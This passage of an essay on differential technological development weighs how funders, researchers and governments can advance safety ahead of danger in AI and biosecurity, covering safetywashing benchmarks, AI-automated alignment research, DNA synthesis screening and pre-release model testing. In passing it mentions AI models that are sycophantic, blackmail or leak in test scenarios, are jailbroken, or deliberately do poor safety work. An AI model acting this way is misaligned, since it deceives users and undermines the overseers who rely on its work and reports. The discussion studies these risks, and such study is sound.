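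Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, connects this with his account of when markets supply safety. In 2016 users quickly taught Microsoft's new chatbot, Tay, to post racial slurs, and he thinks the embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop methods such as RLHF. Like Dafoe, he thinks companies have commercial reasons to do much of this work anyway. He compares alignment to making matches "safe", but countries deal with fire mainly through building materials, alarms and inspections, and the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. He wants similar investment in making the world outside the AI system harder to damage.

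Nielsen calls Christiano's defence "thoughtful but unconvincing", but he doesn't estimate how much sooner superintelligence will arrive because of alignment work. His argument is strongest against alignment methods that customers already want, and weaker where the danger is the AI system itself. An AI that already ran factories and power grids could do great harm without discovering any new weapon, and people would then need alignment to protect them. Nielsen agrees that someone has to prevent such harm, but treats this as one part of a larger problem.

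### How far safety scores follow capability

Funders could avoid some of this trouble if they could tell safety progress from general progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether the usual benchmarks can distinguish the two. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. It gave each model a capability score, which they compared with its results on safety benchmarks.

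A correlation of 100 per cent means the two scores rank the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
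| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −88% |

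Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. They called this safetywashing. It can come from public relations, researchers who want safety grants, or the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

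The scoring rule alone can determine whether a benchmark tracks capability. When a model is well calibrated, its answers given with 70 per cent confidence, for example, are right about 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 20 per cent.

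Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models score better on safety benchmarks. Their results don't measure spillover, which is about whether safety research makes models more capable. A safety method could speed up AI a great deal even if its benchmark had no correlation with capability. The study is more useful for finding neglected problems. Ren and colleagues would rather have safety researchers work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow than on those that larger models will solve anyway. This is sensible advice, though a solution that arrives with larger models might still arrive after the danger.

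The models in that study are now old, and later results vary with the kind of safety measured and the models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the general knowledge of about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In a larger set of about 40 models, the correlation was 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, though with wide margins of error.

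Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. They saw what looked like a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety when they tested seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

Such a relationship can change quickly, as it did for sycophancy. The larger of Google's Gemini 2.5 models was more sycophantic than the smaller one, as the 2024 correlation would suggest, but *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found the reverse for Gemini 3.0.

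Comparisons of older and newer models also give mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the newer of its 72 models broke safety rules less often. But in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), five of nine successor models did better than their predecessors and four did worse. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

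A funder can't count on the next model being safer, but deliberate effort does seem to help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict. Wang and colleagues found that equally knowledgeable models from different developers differed in safety. Developers' choices could explain the difference, although the data can't show the cause. These findings support the idea that people can advance safety separately from capability, but they leave open whether the same work also made the models more capable.

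### Directing AI labour to safety first

If AI systems take over much of AI research, the order in which safety and capability advance may depend on which research they do. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable systems can help build more capable ones, which speed up the work further. In the other, they can help people make AI safe, so that people can safely use stronger systems and get more help from them. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

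Keeping safety work ahead of capability means applying differential technological development to the labour of AI systems. Suppose, for example, that with research at human speed, a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the protection against it is 30 months away.

| Capability research | Safety research | Danger arrives | Protection arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | Human speed | Month 24 | Month 30 |
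| 3 times faster | Human speed | Month 8 | Month 30 |
| 3 times faster | 3 times faster | Month 8 | Month 10 |
| 3 times faster | 4 times faster | Month 8 | Month 7.5 |

Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the protection against it is 30 months away, leaving six months unprotected. If AI triples the speed of both capability and safety research, the unprotected period shrinks to two months, but the danger still comes first. The protection comes first only if AI speeds up safety research by more than 1.25 times as much as capability research. If AI triples the speed of capability research alone, the unprotected period grows to 22 months.

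Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", when AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. If governments and companies can agree to only a limited pause, he would rather use it then, because AI could do a great deal of safety work, including researching alignment, improving risk forecasts, and building tools to check whether rivals are keeping an agreement.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that the sweet spot exists or would last long. An AI system might deliberately do poor safety work, or people might fail to tell good work from bad. Some people, including the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as he understands them, think AI can't safely help until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. If they are right, no division of AI labour will be enough, and the world needs a long pause instead.

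*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a similar case for a wider range of tools, including AI for forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification and screening for dangerous viruses. Forethought expects companies to build valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, so it doubts that anyone could bring one forward by decades. The most profitable or fashionable applications might arrive only a few weeks or months sooner, but neglected ones might arrive many months or even years sooner. While AI is improving quickly, that could be enough for a remedy to arrive before the danger rather than after it.

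Its suggested methods are practical. An organisation can collect specialised training data, write a test for developers to aim for, persuade an AI company to devote computing power to the problem, or prepare hospitals and governments to use a tool as soon as it works. It can usually do these things without anyone else's agreement. Forethought thinks about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on this work.

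These are estimates of what could happen, and they include no example where anyone measured the time gained. The tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination tools might help a small group hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments might help people extort others with credible threats.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested automated alignment research at Anthropic. Their AI agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small, openly available models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

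This is real progress on safety, and the human researchers are a demanding comparison. But the study did not test what the agents could have done for capability, so it doesn't show whether safety gained a lead. A more useful test would give the same agents the same computing budget for one safety problem and one capability problem, then compare each result with what people achieve. Because the study used small models, it also doesn't show whether the methods work on much larger ones.

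Choosing worthwhile research may be harder to automate than carrying it out. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best model had little clear advantage over guessing. Newer models didn't improve on that score. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

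The two results are compatible. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave the agents failures that were already defined and measurable, whereas *TASTE* requires a judgement about which problems and methods are worth pursuing. If people must still make those judgements, the time they take limits how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose judgement takes a quarter of the time in an ordinary project. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only four times faster. In the example above, safety research must be 3.75 times faster for the protection to arrive first, which is barely below that limit.

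Capability research needs judgement too, but it often has a score to improve, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. AI labour may therefore advance capability more than safety unless somebody makes more safety problems measurable. This supports Forethought's advice to write new tests, provided the tests don't have the flaws Ren and colleagues found.

### Machine-checked software

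Computer security has an unusually clear way to check protective work, called formal verification. Somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. Carlsmith suggested in 2025 that AI could transform the world's security if it verified enough code. Until recently, verification was far too slow for that. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

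In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude, in a project with a partner, Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could prove anything. One set of proofs, for a library used with RISC-V computer chips, shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

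Here AI has sped up a defence that would have taken human experts far longer. A proof that rules out a type of attack also has an advantage over ordinary bug-fixing, because its protection doesn't weaken as AI makes attackers more capable. But the protection lasts only while the code stays the same, and it covers only the property that somebody chose to prove.

Attackers can also target unverified software. If a system depends on 100 libraries, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, the chance of at least one such flaw is 63 per cent. Verifying half of the libraries perfectly would lower it to about 40 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but still leaves the system exposed. The count of 123 libraries covers only the defenders' side, so it can't show whether they are ahead. That would require comparing how quickly AI secures important software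 with how quickly it helps attackers break in.

### Giving defenders a strong model first

A developer can also let defenders use a strong model before everyone else. Defenders can then search for weaknesses and repair them before attackers have the same tool. This changes the order in which people get a technology without delaying its invention.

The United States has begun to arrange something similar. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

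Thirty days may be enough to find a flaw but not to fix it everywhere. If organisations repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, giving defenders the model 30 days before attackers get it protects half of the computers, and a 90-day lead protects about 88 per cent. The lead could also end early if a rival company released a similar model to everyone, so its length depends on how soon attackers get any model that is good enough.

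A government's intelligence agencies might also keep a newly discovered flaw secret to use it against other countries, which would leave the public no safer. Outsiders can't easily check what the government does with its early access. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so there is no public count of how many flaws were repaired in time.

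### Neglected work or a licence to build

On the more favourable of two readings of these cases, DTD helps identify useful AI work that the market would deliver too late. Customers rarely ask for machine-checked proofs of the free software that their products depend on, and a company earns little by testing whether a model might blackmail somebody in an unlikely situation. A funder looking only for good AI research could easily overlook both kinds of work.

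On the other reading, a developer can use DTD to justify almost anything it already wanted to build, even superintelligence, which Bostrom once counted as protective. Nielsen observes that AI companies often say they need to build better systems to make progress on alignment. He thinks that they are right about alignment in the usual sense, but that the better systems will also help other people build dangerous ones. Even he has considered the idea of a company developing superintelligence for protective purposes.

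One way to tell the two readings apart is to ask whether the protective work needs a stronger model than anyone has built. Existing models did the proofs and the automated alignment research, so these results are a good reason to spend more of today's computing power on safety, but a weak reason to train the next model sooner. A developer could reply that the next model will do the same work better. But that model will probably also speed up capability research, so the developer would have to show that safety gains more.

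Safety work also adds less if the developer would have done it anyway for commercial reasons. In hindsight, this is mostly true of RLHF, although few people knew in 2017 how valuable the method would become. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work would address.

Carlsmith's argument is particularly easy to use selectively. A company could cite the sweet spot as a reason to reach more capable AI quickly and then carry on past it. Carlsmith says that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink while promising to stop at the last moment. His plan depends on staying in the sweet spot for as long as possible, so a company that relies on his plan should say in advance which capabilities would make it stop and who could hold it to that promise.

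## What funders, researchers and governments are told to do

Most advice on differential technological development (DTD) is less specific than a promise to stop at a named capability. Sandbrink and his co-authors give the fullest list of recommendations in their journal paper. They suggest that DTD could inform government research budgets, technology regulation, philanthropic research funding and companies' social-responsibility programmes. They advise governments, philanthropists and companies in much the same way, to apply the principle across a whole portfolio of technologies. They add that this can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies, and cite clean energy, which began to replace fossil fuels long after most of the world depended on them.

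They also admit, in a passage quoted in the online post *Thinking Out Loud*, that delaying a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead the field. They think international organisations may have the most influence over technologies that could shift global power. A foundation or laboratory in a crowded field such as AI therefore can't use much of the advice. Most of what it can use is about which of its own projects to do first.

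### Funders: comparing projects instead of scoring them singly

Grant committees usually score one proposal at a time, so they can miss projects that are worth funding only together. Suppose a toolkit for engineering viruses would bring $20 million in medical benefits but $25 million in expected harm from accidents and misuse. A committee that considers it alone should reject it. A safeguard that would cut the harm to $5 million also looks worthless alone, because without the toolkit there is no harm to reduce. Together they are worth $15 million before costs, as long as the safeguard is ready first.

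Many committees would not notice the $25 million. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, grant reviewers mainly consider a project's financial costs and have less developed tools for estimating its risks to the public.

In his doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), Sandbrink proposes that funders score virology projects for dual-use risk, the risk that somebody could use the results to do harm. Funders would use the score to break ties between projects on the edge of winning a grant. This would change some decisions with little loss, since success near an NIH cut-off is already close to random. It would also give scientists a reason to propose safer projects. A tiebreaker would not stop a dangerous proposal that reviewers rank near the top, but Sandbrink thinks existing oversight handles high-risk projects effectively and misses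 the more diffuse risks.

The funder needs reliable scores. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, note that little empirical research exists on how far reviewers agree about a project's risks. A funder could ask two groups of reviewers to score the same fifty applications separately. If the scores barely match, the tiebreaker is little better than a lottery and takes more work.

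When it is unclear whether a project would do more good than harm, Wiblin would look for one that is clearly good, though he also raised the case of a project with a 55 per cent chance of doing enormous good. His advice works best when the possible loss is about as large as the possible gain. If both are $100 million, the 55 per cent project is worth $10 million on average, so a project certain to do $11 million of good is better. If the possible loss is only $20 million, the uncertain project is worth $46 million on average, and a safe project worth as much may be hard to find. A funder that applied the advice to everything would also have to stop paying for most basic science, because its eventual uses are nearly always unclear.

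Some funders avoid the problem by concentrating on one protective technology and setting targets for it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) describe the targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, for screening synthetic DNA orders. Suppliers screen an order by checking both the customer and the sequence. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting genetic material cheaply and easily, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

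The funder should pay some attention to what suppliers disclose, even if improving the software looks like the more obvious project. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those recognise the sequence, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72 per cent chance of having the order caught. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them.

### A worked choice between pathogen detection and general biology

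Suppose a foundation can spend $5 million on either improving a network that detects unfamiliar pathogens or funding general biology. It normally counts benefits to patients with existing diseases. On that measure, it expects $24 million of benefit from detection and $30 million from biology, so it would choose biology.

It then considers the effect on risk. The effect of detection is easy to trace because laboratories notice a new virus sooner and warn officials, who then respond. The effect of general biology is harder to judge because it helps both attackers and defenders. Clancy uses a simple model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* to argue that it favours defenders. In the model, large organisations can use the newest science, while small groups that might misuse it are *T* years behind. If science grows at rate *g*, the ratio of defensive to offensive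 capability is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*, so it rises when science speeds up.

With a lag of 15 years, raising growth from 3 to 4 per cent a year improves the ratio by about 16 per cent. If AI gives small groups half of the capabilities they lack, the improvement drops to about 6 per cent, and if AI gives them all of those capabilities, the improvement disappears. A better ratio also doesn't guarantee less harm, because attackers still become more capable in absolute terms. The foundation decides it is unsettled whether the biology grant raises or lowers catastrophic risk, and counts that effect as zero.

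It then estimates the value of earlier detection. It assumes that small groups will be able to engineer a pandemic virus in about ten years, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that good detection will arrive after that. In each year without detection there is a 0.5 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic costing $1 trillion, and early warning would cut the cost by a fifth. Bringing detection forward by a year is therefore worth $1 billion if detection would otherwise have been late, or $600 million on average.

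The grant is far too small to bring detection forward by a year. It pays for ten researchers for two years in a field that already has 500. The headcount formula given earlier leads to these results:

| Assumption about the ten researchers | Detection arrives sooner by | Extra benefit | Total benefit of the detection grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are new to the field, proportional returns | 15 days | $24 million | $48 million |
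| All are new to the field, square-root returns | 7 days | $12 million | $36 million |
| Half would have worked on detection anyway, square-root returns | just under 4 days | $6 million | $30 million |

DTD changes the foundation's choice in the first two rows. In the third row the grants tie, so the decision depends on who would take the new jobs, which the foundation can ask the applicant. The choice depends just as much on the pandemic forecast. If the yearly chance is 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, the extra benefit is at most $2.4 million and biology is the better grant in every row. Superforecasters' and biosecurity experts' estimates of the danger have differed by more than a factor of ten.

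DTD would have made no difference if detection had already been worth $31 million to ordinary patients. It would also have made no difference to a foundation whose ordinary cost-benefit analysis included rare pandemics and when their remedies would arrive, because that analysis would already count the same $600 million. DTD gives other foundations a reason to include these factors.

### Researchers and engineers: choosing a topic and an order of work

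A scientist has far more influence over her own laboratory than over her whole field. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines that spread from animal to animal, which some scientists have proposed for wild animals that carry dangerous viruses. These would be cheap because nobody would have to vaccinate each animal, but such a vaccine is itself a spreading virus, and the methods used to make it could help somebody build a worse one. Delivering the vaccine without a virus might achieve the same end at lower risk.

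Suppose a virologist has to choose between developing a self-spreading vaccine and a non-viral vaccine in edible bait. The self-spreading vaccine has a 40 per cent chance of preventing $100 million of harm, an expected benefit of $40 million. The bait vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of preventing $80 million, an expected benefit of $24 million. If the worst misuse would be a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the self-spreading vaccine loses its $16 million advantage once it adds more than a 1 in 62,500 chance of such a pandemic.

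She only has to judge whether the added risk is above or below that threshold, though even this may be hard. If a rival would publish the self-spreading method two years later anyway, she brings its benefits and dangers forward by only two years. This is another reason to prefer the bait if few others are working on it. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives the same answers, provided she includes misuse.

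DTD adds more guidance if she decides to use a virus after all. Sandberg suggests finding a way to stop later generations from inheriting the modification. Suppose this safeguard takes two years to develop and the vaccine takes another two. Either order produces a safer vaccine in year four at the same cost, so comparing the finished projects shows no difference. But if she makes the vaccine first, a self-spreading virus without a safeguard exists for two years. Under DTD, she should develop the safeguard first, which she can do without anyone else's cooperation. The safeguard protects only against accidents, since a malicious person could leave it out.

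Sandberg mentions other safeguards of this kind, such as building weak points into the pathogens used in gain-of-function research and giving engineered organisms a different genetic code so that they can't pass genes to natural ones. Few other pieces of DTD advice do as well on all three tests as the advice to do the safeguard first. It often changes researchers' plans, and researchers know which step is risky and control the order of the steps.

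Publication decisions are harder. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, people who discuss dual-use research often take its benefits for granted but ask critics for evidence of the risks. Michael Osterholm and David Relman, former members of a US biosecurity advisory board, reversed this presumption in the dispute over Ron Fouchier's research on H5N1 bird flu. They argued that a pandemic would be so grave, and the benefits of the work were so unclear, that scientists should err on the side of caution, which in practice would have meant censoring the research.

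Researchers have options between full publication and censorship. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* recommends dividing research into parts, so that scientists can share most of it openly and restrict access to the rest. It warns that scientists will use such a system only if it is simple. Journals aren't reliable gatekeepers, because scientists can post a preprint first, and some preprint servers do no screening. Scientists could instead consider possible misuse when they register their plans before a study begins. They can still change the experiment at that stage, but by the time a paper reaches a journal editor, the results already exist.

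Secrecy can also hinder protective work. Sandberg reports that US secrecy orders on patents kept inventions out of the public domain but also reduced later inventions and commercial use, even after officials lifted the orders. Before withholding a result, a scientist should ask which defenders need it and whether she can send it to them privately.

Advice for engineers is vaguer. In *Differential Technology Development* (2024), a career guide for engineers, Jessica Wen names AI, biotechnology and neurotechnology as fields of particular interest. She describes the relevant employers as "pretty much anywhere that works on cutting-edge technologies", and acknowledges being less confident in these recommendations than in her other articles. An engineer could follow the advice by taking almost any interesting job, which is what critics mean when they call DTD empty. Well-informed people also disagree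 about whether brain-computer interfaces, a kind of neurotechnology, are protective.

More useful advice would name a design choice. For instance, an engineer who works on benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a laboratory, could make the machine refuse any job that screening software hasn't approved. She should do this before the first machine goes on sale, because the company may not be able to add the feature to machines it has already sold.

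### Governments: research budgets and purchasing power

Governments have more power than funders or researchers, but less than they used to. Stanford's emerging technology review (2026) notes that the US government is no longer the main driver of innovation or the main funder of research and development. It can still greatly advance a neglected protective field by shifting its research budget, but it has much less influence over the pace of a field in which companies spend most of the money.

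Even a generous budget for protection may not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology once powerful AI is widely available, because the defences would have to work against every type of catastrophic weapon. If there are five types and each defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five work is 59 per cent. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a weak one against paying for any particular defence, since raising one of those chances from 90 to 95 per cent raises the overall chance to 62 per cent.

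Governments can also attach conditions to money they already spend. Sandberg's history of bans includes a 2006 US law that stopped banks and credit-card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. People found ways round it, but it prevented a gambling market aimed at Americans from growing. The United States now uses its research grants in a similar way to control purchases of synthetic DNA.

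### DNA synthesis screening in 2026

Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers screened orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026 with rules that take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the new requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

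Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening software by trying to get dangerous orders past it. New benchtop machines must block jobs that the software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

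This is stronger than asking suppliers to certify themselves, but it leaves large gaps. Private laboratories and companies that take no federal money can buy from anyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, gives several experts' concerns. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could buy many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch. She also worried about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

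Congress could close the largest gap. Two bills, one in each chamber, have support from both parties, and NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials had already called for mandatory screening in June, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole US market, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks. Such a law would make DTD's advice much easier for companies to follow, because their competitors would have to follow it too.

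Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the rules may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without waiting for a treaty, to keep their access to American customers. This partly answers Sandbrink and colleagues' worry about fields with many uncoordinated actors, because one large buyer can sometimes coordinate its suppliers. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

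Suppose a government is deciding whether to extend screening to everyone, which would cost $50 million a year. The extension would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year for the first five years, rising to $100 million a year for the next five because better AI and cheaper machines will make attacks easier. A budget office that compares this year's cost with this year's benefit would wait.

If the government acts now, it loses $150 million in the first five years and gains a net $250 million in the next five, which leaves it $100 million ahead. If it waits five years and screening then works just as well, it gains the $250 million without the early loss, so waiting is better. But laboratories will have spent those five years buying machines that don't screen. If those machines let attackers get round half of the protection, the late rule only breaks even. Acting now is better if waiting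 would reduce the rule's later benefit by more than 30 per cent.

Differential technological development (DTD) changes the decision of an office that looks at one year at a time, but an ordinary ten-year analysis that included the old machines would lead to the same decision without DTD. A government that plans to act at the last moment also has to act on time, and the White House issued its new policy 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order.

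### Testing AI models before release

The voluntary US framework for testing AI models up to 30 days before release requires less foresight, because testers can measure what a finished model does, which is much easier than predicting the effects of a research grant. But testing affects the order in which dangers and protections arrive only if someone acts on a bad result, either by delaying the release or by giving defenders the model first.

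Suppose one new model in ten has a capability that would cause $500 million of harm. A 30-day delay would let defenders prevent half of that harm but would cost $30 million in lost benefits. Delaying every model would prevent an average of $25 million of harm per model, less than the $30 million cost. Suppose also that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. If the government delays only flagged models, it delays one in eight. Averaged over all models, the delays then cost $3.75 million per model and prevent $20 million of harm.

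So a fairly good test can make delay worthwhile even when a uniform waiting period isn't. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning leads to the same policy. DTD adds the suggestion that defenders use the 30 days to make repairs, without which the delay would save nothing.

A voluntary framework is weaker than this example because the developer of a dangerous model may be the one that refuses to take part. The administration also hasn't made the framework's details public, so outsiders can't tell whether a test result prompted its request to limit GPT-5.6, or what anyone did with the extra time.

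### Has the principle changed anyone's decision?

None of these policies or grants is a documented case of DTD changing a decision. Open Philanthropy came closest. In *Differential technological development*, Beckstead wrote in 2015 that the organisation expected its views on the subject to inform its priorities in scientific research and, to a lesser extent, in global catastrophic risks. He also wrote that it generally presumed economic and technological development to be good. He named no grant that the principle had changed.

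Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since put a notice above the post warning that some of its content may be outdated. Clancy later advised pursuing faster science and lower risk mostly as separate goals, which would give DTD only a small role in the organisation's general science funding. Open Philanthropy also paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, which shows that it supported studying DTD, but not that it used DTD to choose between other grants.

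Some funders' decisions resemble differential technological development, but ordinary concern about the safety of individual projects is enough to explain them. According to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, the US defence research agency DARPA rejected a proposal from the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, for work on engineered bat coronaviruses. The US National Institutes of Health had judged that similar EcoHealth experiments fell outside its special oversight for dangerous pathogens. In the United Kingdom, the three largest funders of life sciences research review proposals for dual-use risk.

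The same is true of DNA screening. Hopkins attributes its political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. In Britain, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) appeared as a chapter in the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser, but according to a notice in the report, its contributors' views are not government policy.

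A funder could produce better evidence quite cheaply. Its reviewers could rank applications as usual, then rank them again after considering which dangers and protections each project would bring forward. If the funder published the applications that moved across the cut-off, others could see how often the principle changes a decision and check years later whether the changes were wise.
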